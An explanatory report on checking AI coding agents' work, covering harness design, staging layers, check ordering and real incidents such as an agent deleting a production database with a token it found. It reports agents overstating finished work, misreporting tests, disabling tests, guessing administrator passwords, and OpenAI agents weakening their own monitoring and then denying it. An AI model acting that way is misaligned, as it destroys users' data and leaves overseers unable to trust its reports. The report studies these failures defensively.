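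The study also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, while only 6.2% misreported the result of a check. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent its changes to the wrong copy of the project. Another tested a plugin with a simulated client and said that the plugin should start normally, but the real client hung as soon as the user tried it. Claims about checks that never ran may be underrepresented, because users are more likely to notice a program that still doesn't work.

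Users typically needed three more messages to deal with such a claim. The agent typically spent another 5.6 minutes on it, but the average was 12.7 minutes because a few cases took much longer.

An agent may also report a pass from tests it ran on an earlier version of the code. In *AgentSWE* (2026), in which agents build other agents, the logs contradicted nine final reports, and all nine claimed the task was complete. In four of those cases, the final version of the code had never been run. The logs contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion, so an agent's claim of success seems to need more checking than its admission of failure.

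Agents don't always claim success when they take a shortcut. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness on small tasks with a shortcut that looked like a finished job. In 12 runs, most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, while Codex and Gemini CLI each did so twice. The results may look better because the tasks were much smaller than most work in real sessions.

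An agent's false report can also hide changes to the checks themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI described two agents that had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied having removed a monitor, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Evidence from the harness's log

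Asking the agent can help. In Ghosh's study, Sonnet and Opus cheated 52 times and never mentioned the special case unprompted. When Ghosh asked for a final report covering what had changed and anything the user should know, the agents disclosed the special case in all 55 cheats, including Haiku's three. Asking takes one more message, but an agent inclined to please the user might answer less openly if the wording didn't invite disclosure.

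A log is stronger evidence if the harness writes it where the agent can't change it. For each test run, the harness can record the command, the result and a fingerprint of the files, which is a short code that changes if any file changes. It then needs to rerun the tests on the submitted files only if their fingerprint differs from that of the last successful run. This usually adds one test run, and it also catches cases where the agent never ran the tests.

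The harness must also record test results correctly. Ghosh's first scoring program counted some failed tests as passes because the agent had run another command after the tests on the same line, and the program recorded only whether the last command succeeded. Running the tests as a separate command avoids this.

For broader claims, a model can compare the report with the log. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, in which GPT-6 Astra checks a report claim by claim for the kinds of error they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was only asked to look for unfaithful claims, those figures fell to 60% and 79%. FaithDetector requires a strong model to read the whole log. The same researchers defined the errors and labeled the reports, so the detector may do less well by someone else's standards.

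Even an accurate log records only what the agent did. It can show that 225 tests passed, but the harness has to check the right copy of the project to find out whether the fix reached it.

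## Damage that inspecting the file system does not catch

In the invented project, a list of changed files was enough to reveal the loss of `out/notes.md`. Such a list would not show that the agent had deleted a database on another company's servers or sent a password to a stranger. The approver can also miss damage to local files by checking the wrong folder.

### What 290 public reports contain

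Zhong and colleagues collected their 290 reports of agents misusing files from between February 2024 and March 2026. Most (205) were GitHub issues. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labeled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work.

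In 158 of the reports, an agent did confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated damage. The figures on impact cover the 207 cases of harm or demonstrated attack, leaving out those where the answer was unknown:

| Question | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote or overwrote files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
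| What did it affect outside the project? | System files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13% (42% in total) |
| How did it react? | Carried on as if nothing was wrong 68%, apologized 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, partly or not at all 40% |

The model contributed to 168 reports, the harness to 218 and the user to 105, with an average of 1.7 of these causes per report. For example, a model might delete files it was supposed to rename, while a filter misses the deletion and the user has turned off approval prompts.

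| Role | Main causes (number of reports) |
|---|---|
| Model | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), an attacker's instructions followed (21) |
| Harness | Failed protections (147), fixed rules that were too loose or too strict (130) |
| User | Automatic approval (80), approval prompts with too little information (31) |

A better model would not fix everything in the first row, because in 28 reports the harness had dropped the user's instruction while condensing a long conversation. Strict rules can also lead to damage if users turn protections off to get around them. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

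The harness's large share may partly reflect the sources, since people often use GitHub issues to report program faults. The share also depends on the definition, because one can describe almost any accident as a failed protection.

Public reports can't show how often accidents happen. Claude Code appears in 97 of them and Codex in 61, but these counts depend on how many people use each product and where they complain. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than a file they restored in a minute, so the 40% figure probably overstates how often damage is permanent. Silent leaks are probably underreported because users don't notice them. The unnoticed cases in the study came from security researchers. Because the study is about files, it provides little evidence of how often agents damage remote services.

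### A copy with links back to the originals

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post is no longer online. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the most precise account and notes that nobody had independently confirmed the loss, so the details below rest on the developer's word.

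InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes a developer who was using an AI coding agent to repair software that analyzes historical stock-options data. The developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten of eleven repair tasks went well. The eleventh was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing fixes.

An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. These led to the live project. A simplified version with invented names looks like this:

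```
project\data\prices.csv     the original file
mirror\data                 a junction to project\data
```

The agent's script followed the junction and deleted the files in the folder it pointed to, whereas deleting the junction would have removed only the link. `mirror\data\prices.csv` and `project\data\prices.csv` are the same file, so deleting one deletes the other. The script logged 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror.

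The script also damaged the `.git` folder. According to InternetUA, git's index survived but the stored file contents did not, so git could still list thousands of file names but not restore the files. The developer had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository.

Listing the mirror afterwards would have suggested success, because the old copy was gone. The mirror was a precaution, like the working copies that some harnesses make for their agents, but its links allowed writes to reach files outside it. A harness that relies on a copy should check it for links that lead outside, and either replace them with real copies or block writes through them.

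A staging layer that covered the whole disk would have kept the original files, and its report would have shown tens of thousands of deletions in the live project. YoloFS works this way but runs only on Linux. A sandbox would have helped only if it had allowed writing to the mirror but not to the live project. Antipov points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't run on Windows without WSL2, a Linux environment for Windows. A recent backup on another machine would not have stopped the script, but it would have made the accident much less serious.

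Redirected folders may have contributed to another case. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reports losing about 240 GB, including the contents of a Downloads folder they had moved to another drive and mapped to its new location.

### A folder that was never created

An older accident shows the kind of error that checking a folder at the right time can catch. In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. The command to create the new folder failed. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, which relies on Gupta's report, the agent continued as if the folder existed, and its move commands overwrote all but one of the files.

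The mechanism is simple. If the destination folder doesn't exist, a move command can treat the folder's name as a new name for the file:

```
move a.txt ..\new     a.txt becomes a file called "new"
move b.txt ..\new     b.txt replaces it
```

Each command, taken alone, succeeds. Listing the parent folder after the first step would have shown that `new` was missing. Listing it again after the first move, before any data had been lost, would have shown a file where the folder should be.

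Gupta published the story under the name anuraag2601 in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. In its apology, the agent guessed that it had sent the files to an unknown location and wrote that security restrictions kept it from searching outside the project. If the moves had overwritten the files, a wider search would not have found them. An agent that misread the state of the disk before an accident may also misread it afterwards.

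To remedy this, the harness or the agent can list the files in the folder after every command that later steps depend on. This takes little work, but it can't restore anything a command has already overwritten, so it works best with a snapshot taken before each command. It can also miss files that have the right names but the wrong contents.

### A database deleted with a forgotten key

On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in the company's "staging environment" (a test version of an online service, unrelated to the staging of file changes). It ran into a login problem and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting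 provider.

The agent used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also be used to delete volumes. A single request deleted the live data and the backups stored with it, which Crane says took nine seconds.

Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that Railway's API (the interface through which programs give it instructions) carried out the request at once. Crane says Railway did not offer more limited tokens, while Abdelwahab says it did but concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

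The agent's reason for the deletion is less certain. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution because some of the story comes from the chatbot itself. A model's explanation after the fact may not match what led it to act.

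Neither account suggests that the agent damaged a local file. Git, a snapshot or a staging layer would have had nothing to restore, and a list of changed files could have been empty. An effects report like CAPER's would have contained two warning signs, the token and the connection to Railway. Running the command without network access would have prevented the deletion.

An agent that manages a hosted service can't reach it with the network turned off, and a list of permitted websites would probably have included Railway. Holding the request for approval would have helped if the approver had recognized that the volume contained live data, but the request identified the volume only by a long code.

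### Limits set by the remote service

The most dependable protection against this accident would have been a token that couldn't delete the volume. Railway's servers would have refused the request no matter what the agent believed or how it phrased the command. But a limited token still lets the agent make any mistake that its permissions allow, and some services don't offer one. Datta (2026) explains in *Railway's security incident* that a password for the database service Prisma Postgres always gives full access, so its owner can't make it read-only or restrict it to certain tables.

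A service can also delay deletion. At the time, Railway let users undo a deletion within 48 hours if they made it through the website, but not if they made it through the API. A Railway employee explains this difference in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a forum thread about a volume deleted eleven days before the PocketOS accident. Railway has since added the 48-hour window to its API.

A delay helps only if someone notices in time, and it can confuse anyone who checks the deletion by listing what remains. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer posting as meirelon saw deleted volumes still listed, concluded that the deletions had failed and kept repeating them. Railway replied that the volumes were in the 48-hour window and that it had emailed a link to restore them. An agent could easily make the same mistake, so it needs to read each volume's status as well as its name.

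According to Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, its tool refuses the most destructive commands from an agent it detects until a person consents. This safeguard works only if the tool recognizes the agent and the command goes through the tool. It would not have covered the PocketOS agent's request, which went straight to the hosting provider.

Backups kept in another place, under a different login, help whatever the cause of the loss. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the PocketOS data within three days, apparently in full. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps off-site backups for disasters. The recovery still came too late to prevent disruption. In the meantime, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. Its customers had people arriving to collect cars and no record of their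 bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct them from payments, calendars and emails.

### Secrets already read and messages already sent

Comparing files before and after a command runs will not reveal that the command read one, because reading a file leaves its contents unchanged. Zhong and colleagues describe a project with a malicious dependency, which is outside code that the project uses. When the agent runs an ordinary build command, the dependency's build script reads the user's SSH key, which gives access to other machines. The approval prompt shows only the build command.

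Read permissions like those in YoloFS can prevent this. By default, YoloFS asks the user before a command opens anything in the home folder. But the user has to know whether the request makes sense, and some tasks require a secret. Once the user allows the read, a file permission can't control what the program does with the contents.

It is safer not to leave long-lived secrets where the agent can find them. Railway lets users connect an agent by approving it in a browser and choosing which projects it may access. The connection uses short-lived tokens and stores none on the disk. A stolen token therefore expires fairly soon, but the agent can still misuse its access while it lasts.

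The user has to replace a leaked secret, which can take more than one step. After an October 2026 incident, unrelated to coding agents, in which attackers may have read secrets that customers had stored with Railway, Datta warned that creating a new Prisma Postgres password does not disable the old one. The user also has to remove the old password. Even then, any data that someone has already copied remains exposed.

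An outbox like Cordon's can hold an agent's messages until the end of the task, when someone can still cancel them. This works well for emails and chat messages, but less well for requests whose answers the agent needs before it can continue. Allowing only requests that fetch information would still let an agent leak a secret by putting it in the address of a web page it requests. The site's owner receives the secret even if the page doesn't exist.

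### Code that acts later

Sometimes a change that will cause harm appears in the list of changed files before the harm happens. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a script that replaces `.bashrc`, a file of commands that run when the user opens a terminal. It also adds an attacker's key to the keys accepted for logging in to the machine. In the collected reports, agents also changed an editor's security settings, and one attack gave the attacker lasting access.

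A test run during the check may show no harm from any of these changes, so the approver has to know what each file is for. A harness can help by marking files that start programs, grant access or change security settings, and always asking for approval to change them, as Aegis OS does for build scripts and hooks. Extending that rule to all source code, which also runs later, would bring back approval fatigue.

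An undo can also come too late. Restoring `.bashrc` prevents the harm only if it happens before the user opens a terminal. After that, the commands may already have copied a key or changed something on another machine, and restoring the file only stops them from running again. This is another reason to stage such changes until someone has read them.

### A different result on the next run

A script can also be safe where the harness tests it and destructive where the user runs it. Suppose the agent writes this line to empty the folder of web pages:

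```sh
rm -rf "$OUT"/*
```

The harness sets `OUT` to `out`, and the line deletes the contents of that folder. If `OUT` has no value in the user's terminal, the line becomes `rm -rf /*`, which tries to delete everything on the disk. Staging the test run can't reveal this, because the test run was harmless.

Quotation marks can have a similar effect. In February 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that a script Codex wrote to remove Python's cache folders had wiped a drive. Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) explains that the script put a backslash before its quotation marks. This works in some command-line programs, but it caused trouble here because one Windows command interpreter, PowerShell, was passing the command to another, `cmd.exe`.

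Even tests of a safeguard can go wrong in this way. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the developer lost the folder in August 2026 after a "variable collision", in which two parts of a program use the same name for different things.

Keeping the observed result, as CAPER does, solves this only for a command that runs once. For a script that the user will keep, the agent can make dangerous assumptions explicit. For example, replacing `"$OUT"` with `"${OUT:?}"` makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is empty, but doesn't help if it holds the name of the wrong folder. The harness can also test the script in a sandbox with missing and unusual settings, using the same shell as the user. These tests catch only the differences that someone thought to include.

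### Changes that look like the task

The hardest damage to spot may be in plain view, as in the three YoloFS tasks where the agent mistook damage for normal changes. In similar cases from real reports, agents deleted files that users had asked them to archive or rename, and replaced working source code with placeholders. Zhong and colleagues point out that missing code can be hard to notice when removing it also makes an error message go away.

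A changed-file list is weak evidence here because the user expects those files to change. Stating beforehand what must remain true helps. If the user asks the agent to archive files, the harness can check that every file missing from the old folder has an identical copy in the archive. One agent that was asked to delete only the files it had created deleted all of the project's code. For that request, the harness can compare the deletions with its log of new files, and neither check requires a model's judgment.

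In the invented project, a reasonable rule would be that `make clean` may delete only what the build can recreate. The harness could run the command in a staging layer, rebuild the project and list every deleted file that the build did not recreate. The list would include `out/notes.md`, but also the outdated pages that the user wanted to remove, because the build no longer produces them. The rule leaves the user far fewer files to check, but they still have to say which ones matter.

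## Putting the checks in order: a deployed pipeline and a worked calculation

The rule for `make clean` works only if its steps run in order. The harness stages the command, rebuilds the project, and then lists the deleted files that the rebuild didn't recreate. Order also matters for the other checks, because some need the results of others and stopping at an early failure avoids running the rest.

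### The order of the checks

A workable order has seven steps:

1. Run the existing tests on the untouched project and reproduce the problem the user reported. If a test already fails, the same failure after the edit says nothing about the agent's work.
2. Make the change in a staging layer.
3. Run the cheap computed checks, such as the formatter, linter and compiler.
4. Run the project's tests and any new ones.
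5. Give the request and the diff to a model reviewer, along with the test results.
6. Inspect the net file changes. This comes late because builds and tests also write files.
7. Commit the changes or ask the user.

Step 1 also needs a staging layer, which the harness can discard afterwards. Approval of individual commands happens throughout. If the agent repairs something at step 5 or 6, the harness has to return to step 3, or the user may get untested code.

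Cost gives another reason for this order. When a change must pass every check, and the checks reject changes independently of each other, the average cost is lowest if the harness runs them in increasing order of

cost of the check / chance that it rejects the change

Suppose a linter takes 2 seconds and rejects 10% of changes, the tests take 120 seconds and reject 30%, and a review takes 180 seconds and rejects 25%. Dividing each time by its rejection rate gives 20, 400 and 720. Running the checks in that order takes 223 seconds on average, and the reverse order takes 271. Under this formula, a fast reviewer could come before a slow test suite, but it would have to review the change without the test results.

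The payments company Stripe follows the same logic with its in-house coding agents. According to Stripe's *Minions*, the harness runs a set of linters locally until they pass, then sends the code to the company's continuous integration (CI) servers, which build and test each proposed change. Stripe has more than three million tests, so a CI run that fails over a formatting error is wasteful. Deterministic code runs the linters and pushes the changes, so the model can't skip either step.

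### When to retry, stop or ask for help

A failed check can mean that the code is wrong, that the machine has a problem or that the task makes no sense. Each calls for a different response:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The change breaks the build or a test | Return the error to the agent for a limited number of repairs |
| A command fails for a reason that may pass, such as a lost connection | Run it again |
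| The agent lacks a permission, disk space or a dependency it can't install | End the run and ask a person for that specific help |
| The tests can't run, but the agent can still edit the code | Keep the change staged and label it unverified |
| The reported bug is already gone | Stop and tell the user |
| An approver blocks a command | Roll back, give the agent the reason and let it try another way |
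| The net changes include an unexplained deletion or a new way to log in | Ask the user before committing |

The middle rows follow *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether agents recognize such situations. The researchers took 102 repair tasks that an agent could solve and introduced faults into the environment, such as a read-only source folder. For each run, they marked the step at which the agent's own tool output had shown that it needed outside help. Agents reached that point after 7.5 steps on average, out of a maximum of 80.

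In the runs that needed help, the agents collected enough evidence to stop 98.6% of the time, but 33.5% of the runs still used up all their steps. In a few, the agents guessed administrator passwords, read protected credentials or disabled the tests. All the undesired requests that the researchers detected came after the agent had that evidence.

Giving the agents a tool for handing the task to a person cut the share that ran out of steps from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share that made an undesired request after that point fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The tool led to a few premature handoffs and barely helped Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it. For that model, the researchers had the harness detect the evidence and prompt the agent to review its remaining work. The model's success rate once the environment was working again rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

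Nearly all the handoffs identified the obstacle, but 35.7% only partly described what the agent had done and tested. The harness logs that information, so it can attach the diff and the last test results itself.

Retries also need a limit when the fault is in the code. Stripe gives its agent one more attempt after a failed CI run, and a person takes over if the second run fails. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) reports looser limits for the company's first homegrown agent, which had 10 turns per session and three session retries. The harness that Fan and colleagues built checks for repetition, reminding the agent to change its approach after five identical calls in a row and ending the run after eight identical failures. This check takes little compute, but it misses an agent that varies its failing command slightly each time.

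Low limits make sense if later attempts rarely succeed. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models on terminal tasks. In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. By around step 12, half had passed the point after which they never got back on course, and by around step 16, half had shown a visible sign of the error. An agent may therefore have been building on a mistake for some time before a test fails. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may recover more often, but the pattern favors early checks over a long series of repairs at the end.

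Another option is to clear the conversation and start again with only the original problem. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) found that repeated debugging quickly became less effective, and it tested fresh starts within a fixed total of six attempts, so each one replaced a repair. For a small project, a reasonable default might be two repairs, one fresh start from the first snapshot, and then handing the task to a person.

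### Spotify's background coding agent

Spotify's current agent, Honk, makes changes such as library updates across thousands of repositories. No one watches it work, so the company built a series of checks around it. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes these checks as they were in late 2025.

The project's contents determine which verifiers run. For example, if the main folder contains `pom.xml`, the harness activates the verifier for Maven, a build tool for Java. The agent has a single tool for verifying its work and no information about what the tool runs, so it doesn't have to work out how to build each project. The verifiers extract the relevant error messages from long logs and return only a few words on success, which keeps the conversation short.

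The agent can call this tool at any time, but the harness also runs every relevant verifier before opening a pull request. If one fails, the harness doesn't open the pull request, and the user gets an error message. The agent works in a container with few permissions, and other software pushes the code, so the agent's changes, including any mistakes, stay in the container until the checks pass.

The last check was a model acting as a judge, which compared the diff with the original request, mainly to catch agents that went beyond it, for example by refactoring code or disabling unreliable tests. Over thousands of sessions, the judge rejected about a quarter, and the agent corrected its work in half of those. So about one session in eight ended in a rejection the agent couldn't resolve. Spotify hadn't yet evaluated the judge, so it didn't know how many of the rejections were right.

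Spotify has since removed the judge. The company's chief architect, Niklas Gustavsson, says in Anthropic's *Office Hours* that the judge raised the success rate of pull requests from roughly 20–30% to 80%, but became unnecessary as the models improved. InfoQ's conference report *QCon London 2026* (2026) adds that the judge was too rigid and blocked valid changes. Gustavsson was quoting the figures from memory, and other parts of the system may have improved over the same period.

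The two explanations fit together. Suppose a judge rejects 80% of bad changes and 10% of good ones. If 75 of 100 changes are bad, it rejects 60 bad changes and two or three good ones. If the agent improves until only 5 of 100 are bad, the same judge rejects 4 bad changes and nine or ten good ones. Most of its rejections are now mistakes, even though its error rates on good and bad changes are the same as before.

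Honk still uses the computed checks. It now sends its code to a separate verification service, which runs the builds on Linux or macOS, and opens a pull request only after they pass. These checks depend on the projects having tests. A later post in Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* series covers a migration of data pipelines, most of which had no tests that ran during the build. Honk couldn't verify its work, so the teams that owned the pipelines had to test by hand before merging its 240 pull requests.

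### How many stops are real

The effect that made Spotify's judge less useful is much stronger for destructive commands, which are presumably far rarer than bad code. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 tasks contain a hidden destructive command, and that a check blocks 84.3% of harmful tasks and 1.0% of harmless ones, the rates that Wu and colleagues measured for CAPER. The share of stops that are real is

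real stops / all stops = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of tasks that are harmful (0.001), *d* is the share of those that the check blocks (0.843), and *f* is the share of harmless tasks that it blocks (0.01). The second column of results changes only *f*, to 10%:

| Of 10,000 tasks | 1.0% false blocks | 10% false blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, stopped | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Harmful, let through | 1.6 | 1.6 |
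| Harmless, stopped | 99.9 | 999 |
| Share of stops that are real | about 1 in 13 | about 1 in 120 |

Even with a false-block rate of 1.0%, most stops are false alarms, because there are 999 harmless tasks for every harmful one.

If the 10,000 tasks are spread over a year, at 40 per working day, a user who must read every stop gets one every two or three days with 1.0% false blocks and about four a day with 10%. At both rates, a stop for a real problem comes about once every six weeks. At a minute each, reading the stops takes under two hours a year at the 1.0% rate and nearly 17 hours at the 10% rate.

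The time these stops take matters less than the habit of approving them. After 50 or more prompts, the paid testers in Anthropic's study blocked only about 5% of dangerous commands. A user who did no better with these stops would approve nearly all of the eight harmful tasks that the check caught.

This is another reason to send each stop to the agent first, as CAPER and Claude Code's auto mode do. Anthropic says around 10% of Claude Code sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a denial, and deciding each one would be a lot of work for a person.

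A second check on the stops would also help. If it had the same error rates and made its errors independently, it would confirm 7 of the 8 real stops and only 1 of the 100 false ones. But about 3 harmful tasks would get through instead of 2. Two models often make correlated errors, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes 10 harmful tasks in 10,000. If there were only 1, about 1 stop in 120 would catch a harmful task, even at the lower false-block rate. CAPER's rates come from very small projects and a deliberately hard test set in which a tool hides the damage. The 1.0% rate is based on a single false block among 102 harmless tasks, so the true rate for such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%, or about 17 to 530 false stops in the example. That rate also counts only blocks of the command that completes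 the task. If every command had a 1% chance of a false block, a task with 20 commands would have an 18% chance of at least one.

### What the checks cost

A linter takes almost no time or compute, while getting a model's opinion takes seconds and uses tokens. Giving the model better evidence doesn't have to slow it down. The slowest 5% of decisions by CAPER's approver took more than 6.4 seconds with a report of the effects and more than 11.4 seconds without one.

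The price of a check also depends on when it happens. As *FlowPlan* (2026) explains, each call to the model includes the whole conversation so far. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, a run of 50 turns processes about 2.6 million input tokens. Ten more turns of checking bring the total to 3.7 million, so 20% more turns use 44% more tokens. Providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. Even so, in the runs analyzed in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), this repeated text was the largest cost in every phase, although a token of new output cost roughly 80 times as much. Testing and other validation took up 16.59% of the rounds in those runs.

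A reviewer that starts with only the request and the diff avoids rereading a long conversation. Debate between the reviewer and the coder can use many tokens. *Tokenomics* (2026) measured ChatDev, a system in which several agents play roles in a software company, on 30 tasks and found that the review stage, a dialogue between a programmer and a reviewer, used 59.4% of all tokens on average. One review with a list of specific faults should use far fewer.

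### Measured effects of harness components

Developers usually change several parts of a harness at once, which makes it hard to tell which change helped. Fan and colleagues varied three parts separately: planning, the choice of tools, and the way the harness shortens a long conversation. They tested four models on SWE-bench Verified and 89 terminal tasks, in 176 settings altogether. These are some of the results on SWE-bench Verified, with the share of issues solved and the average cost per issue:

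| Model | Full harness | Without planning | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2%, $0.09 | 13.6%, $0.02 | 10.2%, $0.03 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0%, $0.34 | 46.6%, $0.25 | 42.4%, $0.35 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8%, $2.33 | 67.8%, $3.31 | 69.4%, $1.11 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6%, $3.14 | 69.0%, $4.65 | 45.4%, $1.72 |

With planning, the agent keeps a written task list, which the harness shows it at every turn. This nearly doubled the success rate of the weakest model, which otherwise often gave up before editing anything. For the two strongest models, it cut costs by about 30%, mostly because they did less checking after the edit. Their success rates fell slightly, but the drops weren't statistically significant. Much of the extra checking had apparently been redundant, so an agent should decide at the start which checks are sufficient and stop once they pass.

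The last column shows results for agents that had only the shell, without the special tools for reading, searching and editing files or the automatic error scan after each edit. The largest Nemotron model solved more issues with this setup at less than half the cost, while Mistral solved far fewer. So the scan wasn't essential for every model, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect because the tools and instructions changed too.

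Shortening the conversation helped most when the model's context window was small. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 35.7 percentage points, mainly because runs no longer ended when the context window filled up. With 128,000 tokens, the gain was 2.7 points. The cheapest method overall was to replace old tool output with a short note first, and have a model summarize the conversation only if that wasn't enough. This matters for checking because test logs are long and quickly go out of date.

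The study ran each task only once per setting and didn't vary model review, staging or the limits on repeated calls. It shows that a component can help one model and hinder another, so a harness is worth remeasuring after the model changes.

### Matching the checks to the possible damage

Since every check costs something, the riskiest changes should get the most. Anthropic's analysis of real sessions used a harm scale that combines reversibility and reach. A score of 0 means an action that the user can fully undo and that affects only the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10. The same two questions can decide how much checking a change needs:

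| Change | Can the user undo it? | Whom does it affect? | Reasonable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a staged source file | Yes | Only the user | Linter and tests |
| Script run in a staging layer without network access | Yes, until the commit | Only the user | The same, plus a report of its effects |
| Change to a shared project | Usually | The team | Full tests and a model review, with a person for critical code |
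| Change to live data or a message to customers | Partly or not at all | People outside the team | A person's approval beforehand, and a backup where possible |

The earlier calculation shows why one level of checking doesn't suit everything. CAPER added about 1.3 cents per task, or $130 for 10,000 tasks. That is about $15 for each of the eight harmful tasks it stops, plus 13 minutes of the user's time if they read every stop. The check isn't worth it if the user can restore the lost files from a snapshot in five minutes, but it is a very cheap way to protect a customer database. With 10% false blocks, the reading time rises to two hours per real stop, which may still be worthwhile for the database.

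Anthropic's guide to building verification loops suggests running occasional checks, such as security scans, only on request. Once a more frequent check works reliably as part of the agent's procedure, the team can apply it to every pull request. The guide recommends testing a chain of checks before rolling it out, because chains can use more tokens.

Spotify applies less human review to changes it considers safe. According to its *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*, the company has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes, most without a person involved. Many of these came from fixed scripts that made simple changes, so the number doesn't show that an agent's more complex work can skip review.

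Sometimes the agent can make a change less risky instead of adding another check. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, a user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, which would also have deleted three tables. CAPER's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command because data would be lost without a backup. The agent then copied the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.
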